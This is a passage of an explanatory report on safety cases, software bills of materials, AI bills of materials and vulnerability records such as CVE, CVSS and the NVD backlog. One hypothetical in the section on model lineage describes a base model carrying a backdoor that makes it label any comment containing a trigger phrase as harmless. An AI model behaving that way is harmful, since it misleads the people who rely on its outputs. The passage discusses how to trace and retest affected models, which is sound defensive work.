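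The argument about bias is much stronger, and defenders of safety cases have three main answers to it. The most common is to have someone independent challenge the case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but it made no difference. The offshore regulator was in a better position because it could refuse a case and stop an installation from operating. Its 588 notes also show that its staff had read what the operators sent. Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers who developed GSN, warned that people with the skills to criticise a safety case are often missing even where others can write one.

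Another answer is to make the author record evidence against the claim, as the "defeaters" in some AI safety cases are meant to do. There was plenty of such evidence about the Nimrod, including the ruptured duct and a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. If the format had required the authors to list it, they would have had to explain the leaks or knowingly leave them out. A required field can't make anyone search hard, but it does make someone accountable for answering "none".

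The third answer is to argue about risk instead of safety. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid wanted authors to claim that "the risks are controlled" and to identify where they still needed to do more. Writing "we have not yet assessed H73" is normal in an argument about risk, but it exposes an embarrassing gap in an argument for safety. This seems a real improvement, but a change of wording would not have been enough for the Nimrod team, who had a field for the level of risk and entered the wrong level.

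### What the research has found

In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of the fallacies they found in real safety arguments. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would be a good candidate for inclusion. A taxonomy can help reviewers recognise bad reasoning, but it can't show whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents.

Two studies for NASA looked at the benefits more directly. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases from a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. In 2017 the same researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and identified seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and clarify who is responsible for what. The Nimrod safety case is a counterexample to the claim about responsibility, because three organisations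 worked on it and each relied on another to have checked it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, note that the 2017 study rests entirely on earlier literature, very little of it systematic, and on practitioners' accounts of their own work. They conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. This conclusion is more credible because they work at York and would presumably like safety cases to succeed. They add that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, so it is more useful to ask whether a safety case does better than the alternatives for the same money.

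To answer this question, Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and ordinary certification documents in free text. Researchers would interview and observe the engineers to see whether they understood the hazards better, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a conventional braking system but reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If they are right, safety cases would be most useful for new and poorly understood technology, which is encouraging for AI. But the study would be expensive, and companies would have to give researchers access to real projects.

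In 2010, after many injuries and recalls, the US Food and Drug Administration began asking makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into the body, to submit assurance cases. It asked for more realistic testing at the same time, so even a sharp fall in pump failures would not have shown that the assurance cases were responsible.

GSN seems to have been tested very little. Haddon-Cave saw GSN charts that were yards long, and warned that complexity can be falsely comforting. Kelly thought elaborate coloured diagrams could make both authors and readers overconfident. Heavner and Holloway (2017), writing for NASA, observed that some people find the diagrams difficult to read, and proposed two alternatives, one laid out like a monograph and the other as a table. They illustrated both with examples but did not test them on readers.

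An experiment on the notation would be far cheaper than a five-year study of accidents. Researchers could plant several errors in a safety case, give it to some reviewers as a GSN diagram and to others as prose, and count how many of the errors each group found. If the case were stored as data, software could produce both versions from the same file.

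## Bills of materials for software and for AI

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a program, with their versions and the relationships between them. It is much simpler than a safety case, which needs an expert to judge its argument. Most programs contain a lot of code that their developers downloaded rather than wrote, so a flaw in one popular component can put thousands of products at risk. If every product has an SBOM, software can identify which products contain the flawed component.

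The two main formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), proposed by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, proposed by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. They hold much the same information in different layouts.

### From a flaw to a list of products

Here is a shortened CycloneDX file for an invented invoicing program:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.3",
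  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2021-11-02T09:00:00Z",
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "invoice-app",
      "name": "invoice-app",
      "version": "4.2"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "report-maker",
      "name": "report-maker",
      "version": "1.8",
      "purl": "pkg:maven/com.example/report-maker@1.8"
    },
    {
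      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "log4j-core",
      "name": "log4j-core",
      "version": "2.14.1",
      "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
      "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {"ref": "invoice-app", "dependsOn": ["report-maker"]},
    {"ref": "report-maker", "dependsOn": ["log4j-core"]}
  ]
}
```

The invoicing program uses a component called report-maker, which uses log4j-core. Developers call report-maker a top-level dependency and log4j-core a transitive one. The "purl", or package URL, is a standard name that includes the component's source and version, so two companies that use the same component should get the same string.

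Log4j is a software component that Java programs use to log their activity. In July 2013, the volunteers who maintain it accepted a new feature. Eight years later, people discovered that an attacker could use this feature to run code on someone else's computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructs what happened next. The Board was a US panel of government and industry experts, and this was its first investigation.

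An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. By 9 December people were discussing it on social media. The next day the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, released a corrected version and published the flaw's CVE number, an identifier that everyone could use for it. A company with an SBOM for each of its programs could then have found the affected ones like this:

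1. Take the component and the faulty versions from the announcement. Here they are log4j-core, version 2 releases before 2.15.0.
2. Search every SBOM for log4j-core's purl.
3. Compare the version numbers. The invoicing program has 2.14.1, so it goes on the list.
4. Follow the dependencies back up. Log4j came in with report-maker, so the company should ask the maker of report-maker for an update.

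Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, and by 28 December the latest fix was in version 2.17.1. With SBOMs, a company would only have had to repeat the search with a new version number. The search produces some false alarms, because a program can contain a faulty component without using the faulty part. A vendor can tell customers when this is the case in a VEX statement.

### What happened in practice

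Few organisations could respond this way. No list existed of the products that contained Log4j, so companies and their suppliers had to search for it while attackers were searching too. Within five days of the disclosure, one internet company was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. The US government gave its civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. One department spent 33,000 hours on it, or about 16 years' work for one full-time employee.

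The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, and supporters of SBOMs often use this finding to argue for them. Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, write that organisations with an SBOM could quickly check whether their software included the vulnerable version. But the Board also spoke to groups representing organisations that had SBOMs, and none of them reported having used the SBOMs to identify vulnerable software (quoted in Friedman, 2022, *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make ‘SBOM’ functional*).

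The Board still wanted better SBOM tools and suggested that the government explore a basic transparency requirement for its software suppliers. Its findings show that organisations needed an inventory of their software, but not that the SBOMs of 2021 met that need.

### What governments ask for

US policy on SBOMs began before the Log4j crisis. An executive order of May 2021 called for them in software sold to the federal government, and in July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published a minimum set of seven fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, its dependency relationships, the author of the SBOM, and the date and time the SBOM was compiled.

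The White House budget office later required software suppliers across the government to sign a standard form attesting that they followed secure development practices. It ended that rule in January 2026 with memo M-26-05, calling the old approach unproven and burdensome and arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and can still ask for an SBOM in its contracts. An SBOM is much easier to check than the signed form, because a buyer can compare it with the software.

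In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations, most of them from other countries, replaced the 2021 list. The new *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds ten fields and makes several changes to the old ones.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fields | 7 | 17 |
| Who is named | The component's supplier | Its producer, because "supplier" could also mean a distributor |
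| Which components | Top-level dependencies | All components, including transitive dependencies |
| Origin of the SBOM | Author, date and time | Also the tool, its version, and whether it ran before, during or after the software was built |
| Protection against changes | None required | A hash of each component and the author's digital signature |
| Missing information | Author notes "known unknowns" | Author states whether the information is unknown or withheld |

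The last change would be useful in AI records too, because an empty field in the evaluation records described earlier could mean that nobody measured something, nobody wrote it down, or the developer wanted to keep it secret. CISA wants SBOM authors to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld, and to give recipients a way to ask about information withheld for security reasons. A recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. The document only says what authors "should" do, and it creates no new legal requirements.

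The EU has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which will require manufacturers to produce an SBOM for every product with digital elements that they sell in the EU, from smart doorbells to office software. The Act applies in full from December 2027. According to *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format, and the manufacturer must keep it up to date and show it to the authorities on request, but doesn't have to make it public.

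The Act only requires an SBOM to list top-level dependencies. The invoicing program's SBOM could therefore list report-maker, leave out Log4j and still comply. The authorities or a customer would have to find report-maker's SBOM and look for Log4j there.

### Six tools, six different lists

People rarely write SBOMs by hand. They run a tool that examines the program's files, and different tools produce surprisingly different lists.

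In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 popular projects from the code-sharing website GitHub. They ran the tools in October 2024 and newer versions in October 2025, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. To compare two tools on a project, they divided the number of components both had found by the number in the longer list.

In the first round, agreement averaged 7.84% for C and C++ projects, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. The tool scancode had almost no agreement with the others, but leaving it out would raise the averages only to about 10%, 13% and 16%. Some pairs agreed much more, up to 63.9% for syft and cdxgen on Java projects.

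Every tool filled in all the fields its format requires. This is easy in CycloneDX, which requires only two, the format's name and its version number. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusion of completeness". In the terms used earlier, the SBOMs were valid, but many were neither complete nor true.

The tools disagree partly because the standards leave much unspecified. One tool lists only top-level dependencies, while another includes indirect ones too. Some miss components written in a second programming language. GitHub's tool sometimes adds "pip:" before a Python component's name, which the researchers had to remove before comparing lists. It also uses different databases for its SPDX and CycloneDX files, so it can produce two different inventories of the same project.

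CISA dropped the old advice about tolerating mistakes, saying that tools have improved so much since 2021 that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The 2025 round gives little support for this. Average agreement between tools was slightly lower than a year before, at 6.77% for C and C++, 8.42% for Python and 8.70% for Java. The lists produced by each tool and its previous version shared only about half their components. A company that updates its SBOM tool could therefore see hundreds of components appear or disappear without any change to its software.

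### Checking SBOMs against the real software

Because the lists agree so little, most of them must be wrong or incomplete, but one tool could still be right. To check whether one is, researchers need to know what a program contains.

Wang and colleagues identified the components of 100 Python projects by reading the files in which developers declare their dependencies and tracing every import in the code. They found 660 components. The best tool, GitHub's, found 58.5% of them on average, but it could produce an SBOM for only 36 of the projects. No tool gave the correct licence for more than 18.5% of the components it had identified. Another tool, Scancode, found none of the components, because half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself and the other half listed only Scancode.

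Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, ran a similar test on 600 projects in three languages. The figures are the average share of the real components that each tool found:

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

A good tool can therefore be very accurate on the right kind of project. The JavaScript results slightly overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose only projects with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed component. Accuracy on licences varied just as much. GitHub's tool identified 94.7% of licences correctly in JavaScript, but no tool did better than 27.6% in Python.

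CISA wants SBOM recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed. Based on these figures, that conclusion would be safe for a Java program scanned with Microsoft's tool but unsafe for most other combinations of language and tool.

Both teams tested Microsoft's tool on Python projects. Bhuiyan's team found that it gave the right version for 69.8% of the components it identified, while Wang's team found 11.1%. The teams used different projects, but much of the gap probably comes from how they defined the right answer. In Wang's study, about three quarters of the components had no exact version in the project's files. Wang's team counted a blank as correct for these, because the developer hadn't chosen a version. Bhuiyan's team installed each project and counted the installed version as correct.

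Both definitions are reasonable, because a program that accepts any recent version of a component doesn't contain a particular one until someone installs it. Two SBOMs that look contradictory may describe the same program at different stages, so it helps to record whether the tool ran before or after the software was built, as the 2026 minimum elements recommend.

### Ten thousand SBOMs and one missing field

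The same team also examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None fully met the 2021 minimum, because GitHub's tool never records a component's supplier.

All 10,000 SBOMs had names and unique identifiers for the top-level dependencies, and a search for Log4j would use those, not the supplier. The missing version numbers are a more serious problem than the missing suppliers. In Swift, 98.8% of the SBOMs gave a version for every top-level dependency, but in Python only 29.9% did.

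When GitHub's tool can't determine the version of a top-level dependency, it leaves out everything beneath that dependency. If it couldn't determine which version of report-maker the invoicing program used, the tool would leave Log4j off the list, and nothing in the file would show that Log4j was missing.

The other effect is false alarms. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up a Python component called setuptools in a public database of flaws. The database returned two known flaws for version 77.0.3 but six when no version was given, and a user couldn't tell which of the six applied. GitHub's SBOMs led to more reported flaws than the other tools' in almost every language, but some of the extra ones may be false alarms of this kind.

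### Who receives an SBOM, and who uses it

Researchers generated most of these SBOMs for their studies. Novikov and colleagues looked for ones that developers had made for a practical purpose, such as security or licensing. After excluding test files and research projects, they had 620 SBOMs from 152 of the 26,823 GitHub repositories they searched (about 0.6%). This share may be too high, since 198 of the repositories were in the sample only because a search had found SBOM-like text in them. But some projects may give SBOMs to their customers without publishing them.

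The 620 SBOMs had an average quality score of 7.07 out of 10, which the researchers consider good. The scoring tool checks the structure of the file and whether it contains the recommended information, but it can't detect missing components. Licence information was absent from 139 of the SBOMs (22%).

Companies seem to be further ahead than open-source projects, at least in making SBOMs. ENISA surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025, and 78% had started to adopt SBOMs. More than 80% of the companies expected the Cyber Resilience Act to affect them directly, and 43% of respondents said the Act had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools. About two thirds of the responses came from large organisations, and people who answer a survey about SBOMs are probably keener on them than average.

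Even this group rarely gets SBOMs from suppliers. When they buy off-the-shelf software, 39% never receive one, another 39% rarely do, and only 2% always do. The SBOMs that arrive are often less detailed than respondents need. 27% said they needed a full list of dependencies with the unknown parts marked, but only 12% received one. 45% said that no more than a quarter of their suppliers met their requirements.

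Buyers are partly responsible for this, because only 10% had made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts. They also make limited use of the SBOMs they have. Only 7% reported no gap between producing SBOMs and using them, and most didn't know whether or how their organisation used them. Procurement staff could reject a product with a bad SBOM, but they were among the least likely to look at SBOMs.

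ENISA found that 42% of respondents saw SBOMs as a necessary defence, while 28% saw them as a mandatory burden, a share that rose to 36% in large organisations. The Act has clearly persuaded companies to produce SBOMs, but it gives them much less reason to read those produced by others.

### Do SBOMs prevent breaches?

None of the studies described here measured whether organisations with SBOMs suffer fewer breaches or fix flaws faster. CISA states that SBOMs significantly improve response times, but cites no measurements.

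O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues (2025), in *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, reviewed 40 academic papers. The review's evidence that people use SBOMs for security comes from surveys, interviews and counts of projects that publish SBOMs. In one survey, 17 experts rated the usefulness of SBOMs against supply chain attacks at an average of 4.2 out of 5. In another, 31 of 138 practitioners used SBOMs they received, 20 of them every week. The review also treats the growing number of papers on SBOMs as a sign of growing use, but this is weak evidence because researchers may be responding to the new laws.

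Breaches would be hard to study because records of them are incomplete. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted, but it had trouble reaching even that conclusion because many organisations didn't record such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary.

Response time would be much easier to measure. The next time someone discovers a serious flaw in a popular component, researchers could ask a few hundred companies how long it took them to list their affected products, and how many they missed at first. Companies with good SBOMs are probably better organised in other ways too, so researchers would need to compare them with similar companies that keep a different kind of inventory.

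### Adding models to the list

An ordinary SBOM already covers part of an AI system. Wang and colleagues reproduce part of one for deepface, a free face recognition program. The entry for its facenet-pytorch component lists the author, version, licence and purl. If someone found a security flaw in that component's code, a search of SBOMs would lead to deepface. But the entry has no information about how well the program recognises different people's faces.

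CycloneDX now has a component type for machine learning models, with a small model card inside it. Here is how it might describe the invented comment filter from the section on model cards:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "comment-filter",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5d1c...e07a"}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
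      "name": "small-text-model",
      "version": "2.0"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-classification",
      "datasets": [{"ref": "forum-comments"}]
    },
    "quantitativeAnalysis": {
      "performanceMetrics": [{"type": "accuracy", "value": "0.91"}]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["Not tested on languages other than English"]
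    }
  }
}
```

"modelParameters" describes what the model does, its architecture and its training data. "quantitativeAnalysis" holds test results, each with an optional confidence interval and the group of people or data it applies to. "considerations" covers intended users and uses, limitations, ethical risks and fairness.

Model M's score of 18 out of 60 hacking tasks would fit under "performanceMetrics", but there are no named fields there for the number of attempts, the scaffold or whether the safeguards were on. Those details fit much better in an evaluation record, which the bill of materials can link to.

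SPDX 3 has an AI profile with similar fields for the type of model, its training, its limitations and its test results. It also has fields for energy use, whether the system can act without human involvement, and safety risk, which is rated serious, high, medium or low. A one-word rating is easy for software to read, but it can be wrong in the same way as the "Tolerable" rating for the fire hazard on the Nimrod.

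### The G7's seven clusters

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, grouped into seven clusters. They add to the elements for ordinary software.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: author, date, format, tool and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, how data moves between them, and its intended application |
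| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, architecture, training methods, limitations and lineage |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Where each dataset came from, what it contains, how sensitive it is, and its licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
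| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measures, such as resistance to manipulation, and operational ones, such as uptime |

No element covers the results of dangerous-capability or alignment tests. The closest are the security measures in the last cluster, which deal mainly with attacks on the model rather than harm the model might do. A developer could mention a dangerous ability among the model's limitations, or link to its prose system card under "external references". The suggested content for "training properties" is also a link to documentation, such as a model card.

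The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding the system's level of autonomy to its list. It acknowledged that this could help people assess how much damage a compromised system might do, particularly as AI agents become more common. It left autonomy out because, it reasoned, different countries might deal with it in other ways, including through safety requirements. The omission weakens the list even for its stated purpose, because an AI system that can send emails and make payments is much more dangerous in an attacker's hands than one that only drafts emails. It is still an understandable choice for a group of cybersecurity agencies that had to agree on every element. A simple autonomy field is possible, since SPDX 3 has one, but its yes-or-no answer is crude for a system that needs approval for only some actions.

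CISA added no AI elements to its own list. It suggests that the kind of information in model cards may be useful and refers readers to the G7 document.

### Why a list of parts can't predict behaviour

The Log4j search works because every unmodified copy of version 2.14.1 contains the same faulty code. Once someone has found the flaw in one copy, the version number is enough to identify the others.

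A model's behaviour doesn't come from any one part in the same way. Model M has no separate component for hacking. It gained the ability to solve 18 of the 60 tasks during training, from the combination of its data, architecture, amount of computing power and later fine-tuning. The company has to run the test to get that number, because nobody can work it out from a list of those ingredients. Another model with a very similar list might solve 10 tasks or 30. The G7's system cluster also lists the software around a model, but a reader still couldn't predict what all the parts would do together.

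A list of parts doesn't predict everything about ordinary software either, so the difference is one of degree. From 2013 to 2021, a perfect SBOM would have listed Log4j with no warning, because nobody had reported the flaw. Components that are harmless separately can also cause a problem together. But public databases list known software flaws, and each new entry applies automatically to thousands of products, whereas a test result for one AI model reveals much less about the next.

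An AI bill of materials is still useful for the ordinary software in an AI system. The program that runs a model on a server can have the same kinds of flaws as any other program, and an attacker who exploits one may be able to steal the model or users' data.

### What hashes and lineage can do

The two most useful items in an AI bill of materials may be the model's hash and its lineage, which is the record of the models it came from.

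Comparing hashes computed from two models' we, files shows whether the files are identical. Suppose an outside evaluator tests the comment filter and includes the hash of its weights file in the evaluation record. A company that downloads the filter can compute the hash again, and if it matches, the company has the model that the evaluator tested. This is more reliable than comparing names, because changing even one weight changes the hash. The same check could show whether the evidence in a safety case is about the current model.

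A hash mismatch doesn't show how much a model has changed. Removing a model's safeguards gives it a completely new hash, but so does compressing it to run on a cheaper computer, which may barely change its behavior. Customers of an online model such as Model M can't compare hashes because they never have the file. An evaluator with access to the weights could do it for them, but would also have to confirm that the company was running that file for its customers.

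Lineage allows a search closer to the one for Log4j. Suppose researchers discover that small-text-model, on which the comment filter is based, has a backdoor that makes it label any comment containing a certain phrase as harmless. Searching AI bills of materials for small-text-model would find every listed model built on it, including the comment filter. The result would be less certain than with Log4j, because further training may have removed the backdoor, but the owners would have a list of models to test again.

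Dataset records could help in a similar way. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, people could use its name or hash to find the models trained on it. The G7 elements also include each dataset's use, such as training or evaluation. If the same dataset were listed for both, a program could warn that the test score might reflect memorization instead of skill. The program would miss a test set that was included in a collection of web pages, because the collection would have a different name and hash.

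All of this depends on developers naming the earlier models and datasets they used to build their models, and the leading companies have been particularly reluctant to discuss their training data. If they followed CISA's advice for other software, they would at least mark the missing information as withheld.

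## Vulnerability records, security advisories and reports of AI flaws

A company can search its SBOMs for a flawed component only after someone has found the flaw, named it and announced which versions have it. The software industry has a shared system for this, built around CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. AI developers have no comparable system for harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, although several groups have proposed one.

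### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose a researcher finds that report-maker, the component in the invented invoicing program, mishandles certain damaged files, and that an attacker could use such a file to take over the program of anyone who opened it. The flaw would go through these steps, though the order varies:

| Step | What it adds | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A private report to the maker of report-maker | The researcher's employer, a company that offers rewards for flaws, or nobody |
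| CVE number | One name that everyone can use for the flaw | The US government, for the central programme; the organisations that issue numbers pay their own staff |
| Severity score | A number from 0 to 10 | Usually the organisation that issued the CVE number |
| Enrichment | The type of flaw, useful links and a standardised list of affected products | The US government |
| CSAF advisory | Which of a vendor's products have the flaw, and how to fix them | The vendor |
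| VEX statement | Whether the flaw matters in a product that contains the component | The vendor |
| Scan | A list of affected programs on a customer's own computers | The customer, although some scanners are free |
| Patch | Corrected code | The vendor or volunteers write it, and the customer pays to test and install it |

A CVE Numbering Authority, often the software's maker, assigns a vulnerability its CVE number and publishes a short record of it. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA. The US government has been the programme's only funder since it began, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

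Within about an hour, the record also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST's contractors then "enrich" it, as the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains. They spend most of their time on the list of affected products, which must use NIST's standard product names so that scanners can read it. In the 2023 fiscal year, CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million, about half the database's funding, so the database cost less than $8 million to run.

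The maker of the invoicing program still has to tell its own customers. CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) is a JSON format for this. Here is a shortened advisory with an invented CVE number:

```json
{
  "document": {
    "category": "csaf_vex",
    "csaf_version": "2.0",
    "title": "Flaw in report-maker"
  },
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "cve": "CVE-2026-00000",
    "product_status": {
      "known_affected": ["invoice-app-4.2"],
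      "fixed": ["invoice-app-4.3"],
      "known_not_affected": ["stock-app-2.0"]
    },
    "remediations": [{
      "category": "vendor_fix",
      "details": "Install version 4.3.",
      "product_ids": ["invoice-app-4.2"]
    }],
    "flags": [{
      "label": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
      "product_ids": ["stock-app-2.0"]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The company's other product, stock-app, also contains report-maker but never runs the faulty part. The lines about stock-app are an example of VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which gives each product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A scanner that reads the VEX statement can drop the false alarm that an SBOM search would raise for stock-app.

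### What the shared numbers have achieved

CVE numbers have become the usual names for software flaws. In *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025), 98% of the flaws found by seven scanning tools had CVE numbers, though six other kinds of identifier also appeared. The EU's vulnerability database is also based on CVE numbers.

Records of the same flaw are hard to match without a shared number. Churakova and colleagues give the example of a flaw in Jinja, a component that generates web pages. The flaw has a different identifier in each of three databases. One public database links two of these identifiers, but nothing links the third directly to the CVE number.

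In the 30 days to 7 April 2026, the NVD had about 300,000 users, who together downloaded an average of 22 terabytes of data a day.

The system also manages to number far more flaws than it used to. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General projected that the year's total would pass 60,000, nearly ten times the figure of a decade earlier. By September the forecast was 96,000 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*), and by mid-November the actual count had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Much of the increase comes from researchers using AI to find flaws, so it doesn't necessarily mean that software is getting worse.

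No company can investigate 100,000 flaws at once, so CISA keeps a list of those that attackers are known to have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog. In early December 2026 it had 1,814 entries with repair deadlines, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in the year to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Roughly one flaw was added for every 300 new CVE numbers, few enough for a small security team to start with.

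Federal civilian agencies must repair listed flaws by a deadline, usually within two weeks. Other organisations don't have to follow the list, but many use it as a guide.

It is hard to tell how much the list speeds up repairs. Attackers already use every flaw on it, so companies would probably fix many of them quickly anyway. Comparing listed with unlisted flaws would therefore overstate the list's effect. A fairer test would compare how quickly federal agencies and similar organisations without a deadline fix flaws, before and after CISA lists them.

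### Different scores for the same flaw

Companies also use severity scores to decide what to repair first. The usual method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), asks eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage they could do. Each answer has a fixed value. For the flaw in report-maker, version 3.1 of the formula gives:

```text
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³)            = 5.873
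exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62    = 1.835

score          = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, rounded up to 7.8
```

The 0.56 stands for a high impact, and it applies to each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other values describe a local attack (0.55) that needs no special conditions (0.77) and no account (0.85), but does need a user to open the file (0.62). A score of 7.8 counts as "high".

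But a rater might not call the attack local. The user opens the file on their own computer, though it probably arrived by email. Raters also have to judge the "scope", which is whether the attacker can harm anything outside the flawed program's own security boundary. These two judgements alone produce four different scores:

| | Harm stays inside the boundary | Harm goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
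| Local attack | 7.8 (high) | 8.6 (high) |
| Network attack | 8.8 (high) | 9.6 (critical) |

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested judgements like these on 196 people who use CVSS. One test case was an Adobe Acrobat flaw that an attacker could exploit with a malformed document. About 60% of the raters chose "local", the right answer according to the official examples, and 40% chose "network". Raters also split about 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws where the researchers examined it.

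Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who used the official documentation did better, but about 30% had never read it. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to lower the score.

CVSS is probably more reliable overall than the experiment suggests, because Wunder and colleagues focused on questions that experts had already called difficult. Version 4.0, released in late 2023, dropped the question about scope, but many organisations still use 3.1.

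The inspector general's staff ran their own test with version 3.1. Three specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two of them scoring each flaw. The pairs gave identical answers to all eight questions for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12%. This is a demanding standard, since two people who agreed on each question 77% of the time would match on all eight about 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and that it double-checks their scores.

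In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of respondents found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. A rough score can help separate a serious flaw from a trivial one, but if a rule required repair of flaws scoring above 9.0, which flaws had to be repaired would depend heavily on who scored them.

### Scanners that disagree

Churakova and colleagues ran seven tools that are supposed to report the known flaws in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Across the same 48 containers, one tool reported 191 flaws and another reported 18,680.

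Of the findings that Trivy or Grype reported, 69% appeared in both tools' results, the highest overlap of any pair. Some pairs had no findings in common, and no finding appeared in the results of all seven tools.

When Churakova and colleagues gave several tools the same SBOM, the results still differed widely, so the differences between SBOMs described in the previous section can't fully explain the disagreement. The best explanation was that the tools look up flaws in different databases. Pairs of tools that shared more databases agreed much more, with a correlation of 0.88.

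The study had no correct list of flaws to compare the results against, so it can't show which tools were right. It also tested automatic reports, which differ from the stock-app statement above. The maker of stock-app knows that its program never runs the faulty code, whereas a scanner may detect only that the component is there. Two of the tools had no field for whether a product was affected, although recording that is the main purpose of VEX. Automatic reports like these are a poor substitute for a statement from someone who has looked at the code.

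### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The NVD kept up with new flaws until February 2024, when NIST's enrichment contract lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor, because a larger company had bought the old one and only small businesses could compete for the contract. CISA also stopped contributing money.

NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. Meeting that deadline required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

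Even some urgent records were enriched late. The inspector general examined 226 flaws that were added to CISA's list of exploited flaws before NIST had analysed them. The inspector general considered one weekday a reasonable limit for enrichment, but 34% of the flaws took longer.

Part of the delay arose because the NVD's software couldn't show which organisation had supplied a piece of information. CISA began enriching records itself in May 2024, but NIST didn't want to use the results if they would look like its own work. NIST finished the necessary software changes in March 2025. Every Eval Ever, the schema for AI test results, avoids this problem by requiring each record to identify its source.

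Even large software companies struggled to use NIST's product names correctly, so NIST's analysts had to redo the companies' entries. Anyone who wanted to add a product to NIST's dictionary had to send an email, which an analyst processed by hand. CISA stopped making product lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record (NIST, 2026). It now concentrates on flaws that could do widespread damage, such as those in critical software, and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has provided one. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can see more clearly which records NIST will enrich, but a company with an unusual product may have to work out for itself whether a new flaw affects that product.

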